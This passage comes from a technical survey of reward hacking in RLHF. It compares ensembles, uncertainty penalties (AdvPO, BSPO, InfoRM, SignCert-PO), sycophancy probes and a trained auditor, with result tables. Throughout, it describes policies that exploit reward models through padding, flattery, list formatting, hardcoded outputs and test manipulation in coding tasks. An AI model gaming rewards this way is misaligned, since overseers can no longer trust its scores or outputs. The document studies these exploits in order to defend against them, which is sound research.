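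To turn disagreement into a penalty, Zhai and colleagues used the standard deviation u of the members' scores:

r′ = mean score − β₂ × (u − average u so far)

An ablation on summarisation, repeated with four seeds, compared policies trained with and without the penalty on the same kind of diverse ensemble. Without the penalty, the gold score still rose and then fell, but adding the penalty eliminated the fall. Diversity among the ensemble members was therefore not enough to prevent the fall when the policy was trained on the mean of their rewards.

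The penalised policy also received a lower score from the ensemble, even though its gold score was higher. Zhai and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages the policy from exploring unfamiliar responses, whether good or bad, and they list excessive caution about good responses among the method's limitations. A new and better way to answer a question can cause as much disagreement in the ensemble as a strange bad answer, and a penalty based only on disagreement would penalise both equally. The formula also gives a bonus to any response with less disagreement than usual, so a padded response with scores of 5, 5, 5 would receive the largest possible bonus.

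### Exploits that every member rewards

Eisenstein and colleagues used their 25 reward models to test how different the members of an ensemble need to be. They compared ensembles of five models with different pretraining seeds against ensembles of five that shared a pretraining run and differed only in the fine-tuning seed, much like those of Coste and colleagues. The test used best-of-64 sampling on TL;DR with 3-billion-parameter reward models. When the ensemble's scores were averaged, the chosen summaries beat the starting policy's 90.0% of the time with different pretraining seeds and 87.3% with different fine-tuning seeds, compared with 85.3% for a single model. The choice of rule mattered less. With different pretraining seeds, taking the minimum score gave 88.3%, and subtracting the standard deviation from the mean gave 89.5%.

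Reinforcement learning separated the ensembles more sharply. This table gives the gold score on TL;DR after training on the mean, at two strengths of the KL penalty:

| Reward model size | KL coefficient | Single model | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 220 million | 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| 770 million | 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
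| 770 million | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 0.03 | 1.59 | 2.09 | 2.00 |
| 3 billion | 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

With the smallest reward models, weakening the KL penalty lowered the gold score in all three setups. At 770 million parameters, it raised the score only for the ensemble with different pretraining seeds. At 3 billion, it raised the score in all three setups, and the two kinds of ensemble ended with equal scores.

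These gold scores probably overstate how well the ensembles perform, because the gold model was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation with PaLM 2, a larger Google model that was not trained on those comparisons. PaLM 2 also rated the ensembles above single models, but its ratings showed more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the responses worse.

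The researchers then looked at how the policies' responses had changed and found five exploits that the ensembles with different pretraining seeds had not prevented. A policy trained to be a helpful assistant formatted about half its answers as lists, compared with roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. On TL;DR, summaries became twice as long, as did the passages they copied from the original post. On a news dataset where the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary that makes few claims is rarely wrong.

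In each case the members rewarded the same change, so there was no disagreement to penalise, as with the padded response. In the terms of the first section, disagreement has a true positive rate of zero for an error that all the members share equally. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensemble members tend to disagree about close decisions but too little about inputs far from the training data, where they may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Preferred summaries in the training data were only slightly longer than rejected ones, and every model extended that preference to lengths absent from the data.

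### How far more diversity would go

These ensembles may not have been diverse enough. Even the models with different pretraining seeds shared the same architecture, source of pretraining text and preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues' results partly support this, since changing the pretraining seed helped more than changing the fine-tuning seed in most of their comparisons.

Each ensemble member's error has a part that all the members share and a part of its own. Averaging reduces only the individual part. If half of the error variance is shared, the mean of five members keeps 60% of a single model's error variance, and the mean of fifty keeps 51%. The variance between the members also measures only the individual part, so as the members become more alike, the penalty shrinks while most of the error remains.

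Recent studies of AI judges, language models that people prompt to assess answers, show how much error even quite different models share. They usually convert the average correlation ρ between the judges' errors into an equivalent number of independent judges:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families as judges of whether one sentence follows from another, taking the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct. On the main dataset, the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. Better ways of combining the votes recovered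 at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

Accurate judges can still make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge 400 pairs of responses. Their average accuracy was 92%, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so by the formula the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same company. The study is also relevant to ensembles that vary only the seed, because two judges trained from the same Qwen model with different seeds had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, and adding the second raised the equivalent number of independent judges by only 0.11.

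Using a different type of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with specialised decision models from two vendors and found that their errors were correlated. The language models repeated nearly all the confident mistakes of one of the decision models.

Hossain and colleagues did find one combination that added independence. Strong commercial judges and weaker open-weight ones shared few errors, with a correlation of 0.07 between the groups. Adding five weaker judges to six strong ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges from different companies. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel was more accurate, by 71.3% to 68.0%. These results are a reason to be wary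 of using the minimum rule in a reward ensemble, because one weak member can give a good response a low final score even when every stronger member scores it highly.

All these studies used fixed sets of questions. Reinforcement learning is a harder test, because the policy's responses shift toward whatever the ensemble rewards.

Using different base models also leaves the preference data unchanged, so every member can still learn the annotators' biases. The extra reward hacking that PaLM 2 detected fits this explanation, though PaLM 2 was also a larger model. Diversity in the labels might therefore matter more than diversity in the networks. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward when either the ensemble's members or the human annotators disagree. It reports 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking, but it measured this in GridWorld,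 a simple simulated environment where a policy has far fewer ways to exploit an error than a language model has. Annotator disagreement also would not reveal a bias that all the annotators share, such as a taste for flattery.

### Memory and computation

A 7-billion-parameter reward model stored in 16-bit numbers takes up about 14 gigabytes, so an ensemble of five takes up about 70. Each response also needs five scoring passes instead of one. Coste and colleagues think the extra training takes relatively little compute, since the members start from the same pretrained model. Varying the pretraining seed takes much more, because each member then needs its own pretraining run. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained T5 models so that others wouldn't have to repeat the pretraining, but the largest has only 3 billion parameters.

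LoRA removes most of the extra memory an ensemble needs. Zhai and colleagues' ensemble trained parameters equal to 1.25% of Llama2-7B, which would add less than 0.2 gigabytes to the model's 14. The ensemble still has to run each member's adapter, and computing the nuclear norm slows down reward model training. A design that needs less computation gives one shared network several small output layers, so a single pass produces all the scores. However, *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles were more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of output layers.

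Averaging the reward models' weights into a single model means that scoring takes only as much compute as with one reward model. It may also make the reward more robust, but each response then gets only one score, so there is no disagreement to penalise.

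## Uncertainty estimated from a single reward model

A single reward model also contains information about how far to trust its scores. Its transformer turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, called *features*. A final layer, the *head*, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products:

r = w · h

Here h is the list of features and w the list of weights. (Most heads also add a constant, which cancels in the advantages.) Pretraining on a vast amount of text shapes the features, while the head learns its weights only from the preference data. If the features are good, most of the uncertainty about a score comes from the weights, and a developer can estimate that part without training a second model.

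### Distance from the training data

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, compare a response's features with those in the reward model's training data. Their uncertainty estimate is

U = b × √(hᵀ M⁻¹ h)

The matrix M is the sum of hhᵀ over every chosen and rejected response in the training data, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix so that it has an inverse. The factor b sets the width of the confidence interval.

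Suppose there are two features, and M has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the training data vary a lot in the first feature and very little in the second. A response with features (3, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.3b, and one with features (0, 3) has an uncertainty of 3b. Because M⁻¹ can be computed in advance, the estimate adds little computation during reinforcement learning.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, the score's error is at most U plus a constant. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network. The formula may also overstate how much information the data contain, because preference comparisons constrain only differences between scores. If the two responses in every training pair were equally long, M could be large in the direction of length even though the comparisons contain no information about how much weight length should have. Ono and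 colleagues describe a statistical alternative that avoids this problem by building the matrix from the difference between the two responses' features in each pair.

The training method, Adversarial Policy Optimization (AdvPO), looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable head within the confidence region. For each candidate head w′, the objective is

mean score of the policy's responses − mean score of reference responses − β × KL divergence

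The policy maximises this quantity, and an imagined adversary minimises it by choosing w′, subject to (w′ − w)ᵀ M (w′ − w) ≤ b². The adversary can therefore change a weight more where the training data are sparse. The reference responses can be any acceptable answers, such as ones annotators approved.

The adversary's best choice has an exact formula. Let g be the average features of the policy's responses minus the average features of the reference responses. The least favourable head is

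w′ = w − b × M⁻¹g / √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g)

In the example, with b = 1 and g = (1, 1), this takes 0.01 off the first feature's weight and almost 1 off the second's. The same reduced weights apply to every response. A penalty based on each response's own U would assume a different head for each response, and no single head could be wrong in all those ways at once. AdvPO is therefore less pessimistic than such a penalty, as Zhang and colleagues prove.

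AdvPO has a potential advantage over ensembles for exploits that every ensemble member rewards, such as padding, because U still grows as the features move away from the training data. However, the score grows too. Suppose the first feature measures length, its weight is 0.5, and the policy has drifted only in that direction. The adversary then lowers the weight by 0.1, so each extra unit of length still adds 0.4 to the score. Because the score and the correction both grow in proportion to the feature, padding keeps raising the corrected score at any length, unless the training data contain little information about length.

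Zhang and colleagues tested the estimate with a 13-billion-parameter gold model, a 7-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter reward model. They trained on TL;DR and on Anthropic HH, a dataset of conversations with comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. U rose on both datasets as the gap between the training reward and the gold score widened. On TL;DR, the disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models, which together are about as large as the single model, did not rise steadily with the gap, and using five models did not solve the problem.

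They then trained reward models on human preferences and compared the resulting policies' answers, combining GPT-4's verdicts with human labels because GPT-4 was sensitive to the order of the answers. The table gives AdvPO's percentages of wins and losses against each alternative, with ties making up most of the remainder:

| Alternative | Anthropic HH: wins / losses | TL;DR: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
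| Ordinary PPO | 31.0 / 20.0 | 75 / 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 25.0 | 55 / 39 |
| Penalty on each response's own U | 36.0 / 24.5 | 67 / 30 |
| Three 3-billion-parameter reward models | 43.0 / 30.5 | 77 / 20 |
| LoRA ensemble | 65.5 / 19.0 | 84 / 16 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 30.5 | 74 / 17 |

On TL;DR, much of the gain comes from the reference responses. AdvPO's lead over PPO shrinks from 57 points to 16 when PPO uses them too, and AdvPO without them loses to the full method by 57 points. The method needs the reward model's training data to compute M, which developers using someone else's reward model often don't have.

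### Words that the training data do not support

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, look for unfamiliar text one token at a time. They keep the reward model's original language-model output alongside the score head and train it to predict the next token in the preference data. A token counts as unsupported if its predicted probability is zero. Language models rarely predict exactly zero, so an implementation needs a small threshold. In their version, Ono and colleagues tried thresholds from one in ten thousand to one in a million.

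Dai and colleagues checked whether this test identifies responses that the reward model scores inaccurately. They paired responses from training runs with the starting policy's responses to the same prompts, and compared the reward model's preferences with the gold model's. The preferences matched on 75.9% of pairs when the responses contained only supported tokens, and on 58.1% when they contained unsupported ones. The share of responses with unsupported tokens grew during training.

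Their method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), uses this test to change the values that PPO's critic learns. It assigns the lowest possible value to any unsupported token and leaves the calculation for supported tokens unchanged. A supported token still loses value if the policy tends to continue it with unsupported ones. If a policy never chooses unsupported tokens, the tokens it does choose have the same values as in ordinary training. A penalty on the whole response would instead discourage every token in it, including the good ones.

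In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters, BSPO's gold score kept rising, while the scores of most alternatives eventually fell. BSPO also still performed well at distances from the starting policy where runs with only a KL penalty had already begun to worsen.

A bad answer can be made of familiar words. Flattery uses ordinary vocabulary and is common in the preference data. Repetition may also go undetected, because a language model often assigns a phrase a higher probability once it has already appeared. Ono and colleagues asked a policy trained with their version of BSPO for seven iconic places in Colorado, and it soon began repeating "Denver, Colorado". Dai and colleagues acknowledge that BSPO assumes a well-trained reward model and addresses only errors on unfamiliar responses. A prompt unlike any in the preference data also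 poses a problem, since it may have no supported response.

### Outliers in a compressed representation

A reward model's features describe many properties of a response that have nothing to do with its quality. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) try to remove this irrelevant information before measuring how unusual a response is. Their reward model, InfoRM, has a bottleneck between the transformer and the score. For each response, the transformer outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution over a smaller set of numbers. The model draws a point from that distribution, and a small network turns it into a score.

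The training objective rewards correct predictions of the annotators' choices and penalizes the KL divergence between each response's distribution and a standard normal. Encoding any information about a response increases this divergence, so training favors keeping only the information that helps predict preferences. This should remove accidental patterns, but not the annotators' own biases, which help predict their choices.

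Miao and colleagues then measure how far each response lies from the starting policy's responses in this compressed space. Let s be the response's position, and let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of the starting policy's responses. The distance, named after the statistician Mahalanobis, is

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

A given shift increases the distance D more in a direction where the starting policy's responses vary little. During reinforcement learning, the policy receives r − γD, where γ sets the penalty's strength. This penalises distance from the starting policy's responses, whereas AdvPO penalises distance from the reward model's training data. A good answer in a new style may therefore lose reward even if the annotators judged many similar answers.

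To test whether outliers were exploitative, Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 label responses that showed common signs of reward hacking. Across four language models and fifteen datasets, the labelled responses lay far from the starting policy's, while the trained policies' other responses stayed close. These results show that the distance picks out exploits GPT-4 can recognise, but they don't measure how often the distance detects exploits that GPT-4 misses. The pattern did not appear in standard reward models, so a developer would have to train InfoRM instead of applying the distance to an existing model.

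The distance can also be used to detect exploitation. If the starting policy's responses follow a normal distribution, a threshold at the 1% significance level flags about 1% of them. The share of the trained policy's responses above this threshold indicates how serious the exploitation is. The false positive rate for the trained policy may be higher than 1%, since its legitimate responses have also changed.

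With Llama2-7B on helpfulness prompts, a policy trained on InfoRM beat one trained on a standard reward model in 58.5% of GPT-4's comparisons and lost 13.9%. Adding the outlier penalty changed these figures only slightly, to 59.8% and 10.9%. The penalty mattered more on harmlessness prompts, where the policy trained with it won 39.2% of comparisons against InfoRM alone and lost 16.3%. Most of the improvement over the standard reward model therefore came from InfoRM's bottleneck.

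### Responses whose advantage could easily change sign

Ono and colleagues' method, Sign-Certified Policy Optimization (SignCert-PO), works with an existing reward model and needs no training data. It measures how much the head's weights would have to change before a response's advantage changed sign. They call this amount the *certified sign-preservation radius*:

radius = |advantage| / distance of the response's features from the group mean

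The formula follows from the linear head. Subtracting the group mean gives

A = w · (h − h̄)

where h̄ is the mean of the group's features. If the weights change by δ, the advantage changes by δ · (h − h̄). Among changes of a given length ε, the most damaging one points directly along the feature difference and moves the advantage by ε times the distance. The sign can flip once this equals the advantage.

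SignCert-PO then replaces each advantage with its least favourable value for changes of length up to ε. This multiplies the advantage by

weight = 1 − ε / radius

The table shows what happens with ε = 0.2:

| Advantage | Distance | Radius | Weight | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | +1.2 |
| +0.5 | 5 | 0.1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| −0.5 | 5 | 0.1 | −1 | +0.5 |
| +0.01 | 5 | 0.002 | −99 | −0.99 |

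The first response keeps 60% of its advantage. The second has a negative weight, so training discourages it even though the reward model scored it above average. The third scored below average, and training now encourages it. Both of these updates are reversed, whereas downweighting would at most stop them. Oddly, as the fourth row shows, among responses at the same distance, those with an advantage closest to zero are reversed most strongly.

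Ono and colleagues justify the reversal by noting that some head within the allowed range gives the response's advantage the opposite sign. But another head within the same range makes the original advantage larger. Their own analysis shows that averaging over plausible heads, instead of assuming the worst, leaves the original advantage unchanged. Setting negative weights to zero would be a more cautious response to a doubtful sign. Their comparisons omit this version, so it is unclear how much of the method's benefit depends on reversing updates.

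Reversals are common. In each batch, the method sets ε so that a chosen share q of the responses has a radius below ε. The best setting for one of the models was q = 0.4, which reverses the updates from 40% of the responses.

### What a small radius says about a response

The advantage can also be written in terms of the angle θ between the feature shift, h − h̄, and the head's weights:

A = length of w × distance × cos θ

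Dividing its absolute value by the distance leaves

radius = length of w × |cos θ|

This expression does not include the distance or the size of the score. If the weights have length 1, the first response in the table has an angle of 60° and the second has an angle of about 84°. A response at 60° with a distance of 40 would have an advantage of +20 and keep the same weight of 0.6, however implausible its score. With ε = 0.2, the method reverses updates only when the angle is between about 78° and 102°.

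A small radius therefore means that most of what makes the response different has little effect on its score, so the radius can help detect strange text. The reward model for Pythia 1B, an open research model, has 2,048 features, and in that many dimensions a shift in a random direction typically has a |cos θ| of only about 0.02. If a response with such a shift scores slightly above average, a small change to the weights could move its score below average.

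The radius is large when the shift lies along the head's weights. If the reward model has learnt to reward length directly, and padding changes little else, a padded response has a large radius whether the padding is one paragraph or ten. The same is true of flattery if the reward model learnt from the annotators to reward it. In both cases the head is confidently wrong, and small changes to its weights don't correct the error.

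Ono and colleagues suggest that verbose and formulaic responses often have small radii because they lie far from the rest of the group. They illustrate this with a small simulation in which responses have six features. Three features have a weight of 1 in both the reward model and the true reward. The other three have a weight of 0.4 in the reward model but −0.1 in the true reward, and the exploitative responses use only these. SignCert-PO suppresses the exploits, but this depends on the reward model's modest weights for the misjudged features. Before the group mean is subtracted, a response that uses those three equally has a cosine of 0.37 with the reward model's weights, compared with 0.93 for one that uses the correctly judged three equally. If the reward model gave all six features a weight of 1, both cosines would be 0.71 and the radius would not distinguish the two kinds of response.

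In real training, the method mostly affects responses with ordinary scores. When Ono and colleagues sorted responses into bins by weight, the size of the advantage varied strongly between bins, but the distance hardly did. The responses with the smallest weights had scores close to the group mean. A simpler version that uses only the size of the advantage achieved a win rate of 54.3% on summarisation with Pythia 1B, compared with 60.0% for the full method and 21.0% without any correction. Much of the benefit therefore comes from changing the updates for responses near the average. Responses with very high scores, where large errors are most likely, tend to keep most of their advantage.

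The radius gives some information about whether the sign is right. Ono and colleagues found that, among the starting policy's responses to 500 prompts, those with larger radii more often had the same advantage sign under the learned reward model and the gold model. The radius also predicted whether the sign would stay the same under random changes to all of the reward model's parameters, with a rank correlation of 0.72. A sign can be stable under these changes and still be wrong, so this correlation doesn't show that the radius predicts correctness.

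### Win rates on TL;DR and AlpacaFarm

Ono and colleagues compared the methods using policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. The main method in each case used one reward model of the same size as the policy. For the ensemble they trained three smaller reward models and penalised disagreement. The table gives the percentage of responses that the gold model preferred to the reference answers after training:

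| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| No correction | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble penalty | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
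| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO has the highest win rate in five of the six columns, but its advantage varies. With Pythia 1B it gains 39 points over training without a correction. With Qwen2.5 3B on TL;DR it gains 1.3 points, less than the variation between seeds. With Qwen2.5 1.5B on TL;DR it does slightly worse than no correction, and BSPO wins by 12 points. BSPO's results are just as uneven. With Qwen2.5 3B it falls 27 points below no correction, although that figure comes from a single run.

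The ensemble did surprisingly poorly with Pythia 1B. Its policy was worse than before reinforcement learning, and one of its summaries consisted largely of the word "help". Using larger reward models in the ensemble did not improve the win rate, which was 5.9% with three models of 1 billion parameters each. Coste and colleagues got much better results with ensembles, so the outcome may depend on the models or the implementation. Ono and colleagues also wrote their own versions of BSPO and AdvPO because they found no public code, and these may not match the originals.

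The ranking for Pythia 1B does not depend on the choice of gold model. Gemma-3-27B, a Google model not used in training, rated SignCert-PO's summaries above the reference 43.7% of the time, versus 25.1% for AdvPO, 21.9% for BSPO and 13.3% without a correction. SignCert-PO also took no longer per training step than uncorrected training, while AdvPO took 45% longer.

A large part of the gain with Pythia 1B comes from avoiding a late collapse. The uncorrected policy's win rate peaked at 55.8% during training, and SignCert-PO's peaked at 62.1%. A developer who could stop at the right moment would therefore lose only about 6 points by using no correction. Finding that moment requires a reliable measure of true quality, so the protection is still useful. But with a very weak KL penalty, the gold score collapsed under SignCert-PO too, which suggests that SignCert-PO and the KL penalty complement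 each other.

Ono and colleagues also tracked how often the reward model and the gold model gave a response's advantage opposite signs. With Pythia 1B, this error rate grew throughout uncorrected training and stayed substantially lower with SignCert-PO. The comparison supports their explanation but doesn't isolate the cause, because the two policies write different responses, and responses closer to familiar text are easier for the reward model to score correctly.

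### More preference data and the choice of setting

Better reward models leave less for the correction to do. Ono and colleagues varied the number of preference pairs behind the Pythia 1B reward model and tried six values of q, from 0.1 to 0.5, at each size. This table gives the TL;DR win rates, with a single run for each result beyond the first row:

| Preference pairs | No correction | SignCert-PO, best q | SignCert-PO, q = 0.4 |
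|---|---|---|---|
| 116,000 | 21.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| About 580,000 | 63.3 | 68.0 | 66.4 |
| About 1.2 million | 55.3 | 77.9 | 77.9 |
| 2.3 million | 64.1 | 56.1 | 43.0 |

With 2.3 million pairs, training with the correction did worse than training without it at every value of q. Ono and colleagues attribute the poor results at this size to a reward model that had overfitted its training data, but uncorrected training did better with the same reward model. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, the correction made little difference at any size, and both methods exceeded 94% with about 580,000 pairs or more.

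The results also depend heavily on q. With Pythia 1B and 116,000 pairs, the win rate was 20.3% at q = 0.1, 60.0% at 0.4 and 53.4% at 0.5. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, it fell steadily from 66.0% at 0.1 to 53.6% at 0.5. The best setting for Pythia would have lowered Qwen's win rate by almost 7 points compared with no correction. Ono and colleagues avoided this by using the gold model to choose q.

The experiments suggest that a developer without a gold model would choose poorly by having people label some of the policy's responses and picking the setting under which the reward model agrees with them most often. For both Pythia and Qwen, the reward model agreed with the gold model most often at q = 0.5. That value left Pythia about 7 points below its best setting and Qwen 13 points below training without any correction.

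## Detectors trained to recognise exploitative responses

Uncertainty estimates flag responses whose scores the training data leave poorly determined. They offer little protection if a reward model has learnt from its annotators to reward flattery, because the preference data support the high score. A trained detector instead flags responses that resemble known exploits. It learns which properties distinguish examples of a fault from good answers, so somebody has to find the fault and collect examples first.

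### Penalties for a known fault

Faults are easiest to penalise when a simple rule can define them. In the coding tasks of *Countdown-Code* (2026), the only way a policy can collect the reward without solving the problem is to edit a file, so a program can detect exploits by comparing the files before and after. A flat penalty for tampering let the true reward recover and keep improving, even in the model most prone to the exploit.

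Flattery has no such definition. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a *linear probe*, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of a model's internal features. Their probe reads the reward model's features and outputs a number S, positive for sycophantic responses and negative for others. The corrected reward is

r′ = r − λ × S

If the probe takes the same features h as input as the reward model's head, then S = v · h, where v is the probe's weights, and the corrected reward is (w − λv) · h, where w is the head's weights. This is equivalent to using a new head that gives less weight to flattery. For example, suppose the features are correctness and flattery, and the original head gives each a weight of 1. A flattering response with features (1, 3) gets a reward of 4, and a correct one with features (3, 0) gets 3. If v = (0, 1) and λ =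 0.5, their rewards become 2.5 and 3.

AdvPO's adversary also changes the head's weights, but it changes them most where the training data are sparse. The probe's correction depends on the labelled examples instead, so it can reduce the weight on flattery even when the preference data strongly support that weight. Papadatos and Freedman's probe read the 16th layer rather than the final features, so their correction was not exactly equivalent to a new head.

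They used only 398 examples to train and test the probe, holding back a fifth for testing. The first examples were opinion questions in which the sycophantic answer agreed with the user. A probe trained on these alone treated all agreement as sycophantic, including agreement that the earth is round. The researchers therefore added questions with a correct answer, and labelled a response to these sycophantic only when the user and the assistant were both wrong. The final probe classified 94% of the test examples correctly, making about 5 errors in 80.

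They generated 32 comments on each of a set of poems and chose λ so that the typical spread of λS was 0.75 times that of the reward. If the standard deviations were 2 for the reward and 3 for S, λ would be 0.5.

The experiment tested how much a user's opinion of a poem affected the feedback. OpenChat-3.5, an open language model, wrote up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems, and best-of-n sampling chose among them. In the prompts, the user liked the poem, disliked it or gave no opinion. GPT-4 judged whether a stated opinion had made the feedback more positive. With UltraRM, a reward model with 13 billion parameters, a larger n made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion, but adding the penalty reversed this trend. With the smaller Starling-RM, a larger n reduced the dependence even without the penalty, and the penalty reduced it further.

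The experiment measured the tone of the feedback, not its usefulness. In the probe's training examples about poems, the non-sycophantic reply to an enthusiastic user is always neutral, so the formula might also penalise deserved praise. It also gives a bonus to any response with a negative S, which a policy might increase by becoming more critical. Replacing S with max(S, 0) would remove this bonus. The experiment used best-of-n sampling, which never updates the policy, so it could not show whether the probe would still work under reinforcement learning.

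### An auditor that learns from the reward model's mistakes

A probe for sycophancy won't detect padding or cheating on tests. Beigi and colleagues' Adversarial Reward Auditing, the two-stage method that multiplies rewards by the gate a^γ, automates the search for exploits.

In the first stage, a generator learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The auditor, a network with 25 to 50 million parameters, takes the reward model's internal features for each response as input and estimates the probability, a, that the response is genuine. The generator gets extra reward for responses that the auditor classifies as genuine, so it keeps producing examples that are hard for the auditor to classify. The generator is updated five times for each auditor update, and training data comes from a store of 1,000 examples.

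Good answers also score highly, so a high score alone doesn't make a response exploitative. The useful negative examples are poor responses that score highly and still look genuine to the current auditor. Beigi and colleagues validated exploitative examples with ground-truth metrics, which are available for their tasks but not for many real prompts. For sycophancy, GPT-4 can compare an answer with the known correct one. For summaries, ROUGE-L measures the overlap with a reference summary. For code, a program can run tests withheld from the policy.

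The auditor's training combines two losses. A classification loss pushes a towards 1 for genuine responses and towards 0 for exploitative ones. A contrastive loss makes the auditor's internal representations more similar for responses of the same kind and less similar for responses of different kinds.

The second stage freezes the auditor and trains a policy on the gated reward r × a^γ, where r is the reward model's score and a is the auditor's probability that the response is genuine. In a test on 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all with high scores, the average reward was almost the same for genuine responses (0.91) and exploits (0.89). The auditor's average probabilities were 0.82 and 0.19. At those averages, γ = 2 gives gated rewards of about 0.61 and 0.03.

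The auditor's mistakes can make the update favour a mediocre response over a better one. If the auditor gave a genuine response with a reward of 0.91 only a 0.3 probability of being genuine, the gated reward would be 0.08. A mediocre response with a reward of 0.5 and a probability of 0.9 would receive 0.41.

### Results on three tasks

Beigi and colleagues tested the method on sycophancy, summary length and coding, with three language models. The coding policy could cheat by hardcoding expected outputs or manipulating tests, and the "gaming rate" is based on GPT-4's classification of its solutions. This table shows results for Llama-2-7B. Helpfulness is a score, length is in tokens, and the last column gives the percentage of problems for which the first attempt passed hidden tests.

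| Method | Sycophancy (%) | Helpfulness | Summary length | Gaming rate (%) | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 36.2 | 41.3 | 148 | 4.2 | 28.5 |
| PPO | 72.4 | 76.8 | 347 | 61.3 | 34.2 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 58.3 | 68.2 | 268 | 48.5 | 31.8 |
| ODIN | 51.6 | 63.4 | 195 | 42.1 | 33.5 |
| InfoRM | 47.2 | 62.1 | 208 | 39.8 | 33.1 |
| Reward model ensemble | 52.8 | 64.6 | 224 | 44.3 | 34.0 |
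| Screening out the highest scores | 55.1 | 50.3 | 241 | 46.7 | 32.4 |
| Auditor's gate | 38.4 | 77.2 | 162 | 19.6 | 35.8 |

ODIN is a reward model with two heads, designed to separate quality from length. The screening method discards responses that score more than two standard deviations above the mean. It greatly reduced helpfulness, as one would expect if many of the highest scores in the sycophancy task were accurate.

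With Llama-3.1-8B, the gate kept all of PPO's gain in helpfulness and nearly returned sycophancy to its original level, at 36.4% compared with 67.6% under PPO. It was less successful in coding, where the policy still gamed 18.4% of solutions, compared with 56.9% under PPO and about 4% before reinforcement learning.

The gate had one advantage in this comparison, because the auditor was trained on exploits of the reward model in use, whereas general defences such as the KL penalty and the ensemble had no such examples. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the value of the gate from that of the examples, which a developer could also use to retrain the reward model.

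### How accurate the auditor is

Beigi and colleagues summarise the auditor's accuracy with the *AUC*, the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR as the threshold changes. It equals the probability that the auditor rates a randomly chosen exploitative response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The auditor's AUC was 0.82 for sycophancy, 0.79 for length and 0.84 for coding, averaging 0.82.

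An auditor with an AUC of 0.82 can still make many mistakes. If its outputs for exploitative and genuine responses followed normal distributions of equal width, a threshold halfway between their means would miss 26% of exploitative responses and flag 26% of genuine ones.

The paper also reports error rates of roughly 4 to 9%, which can't describe the same responses. Suppose a threshold flags 91% of exploitative responses and 9% of genuine ones. If we draw one response of each kind at random, the chance that the exploitative one is above the threshold and the genuine one below it is 0.91 × 0.91, or about 83%. The AUC must therefore be at least 0.83, since it also counts correctly ranked pairs on the same side of the threshold. Under the normal distributions above, it would be about 0.97.

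The low error rates must therefore come from an easier set of responses. This may be the balanced test of 1,000 responses, which drew its exploits from responses already known to be exploitative and so contains fewer borderline cases than a training run does. GPT-4, which saw only the text, also separated the two halves fairly well, with average probabilities of 0.78 for genuine responses and 0.34 for exploits. The AUCs give a developer planning a training run a more cautious estimate of detector performance.

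The estimate that genuine responses keep about 80% of their reward under the gate is also uncertain for coding, because only 2 of the high-scoring coding responses examined were genuine.

Several versions of the auditor, each with part of the method removed, show how accuracy relates to exploitation:

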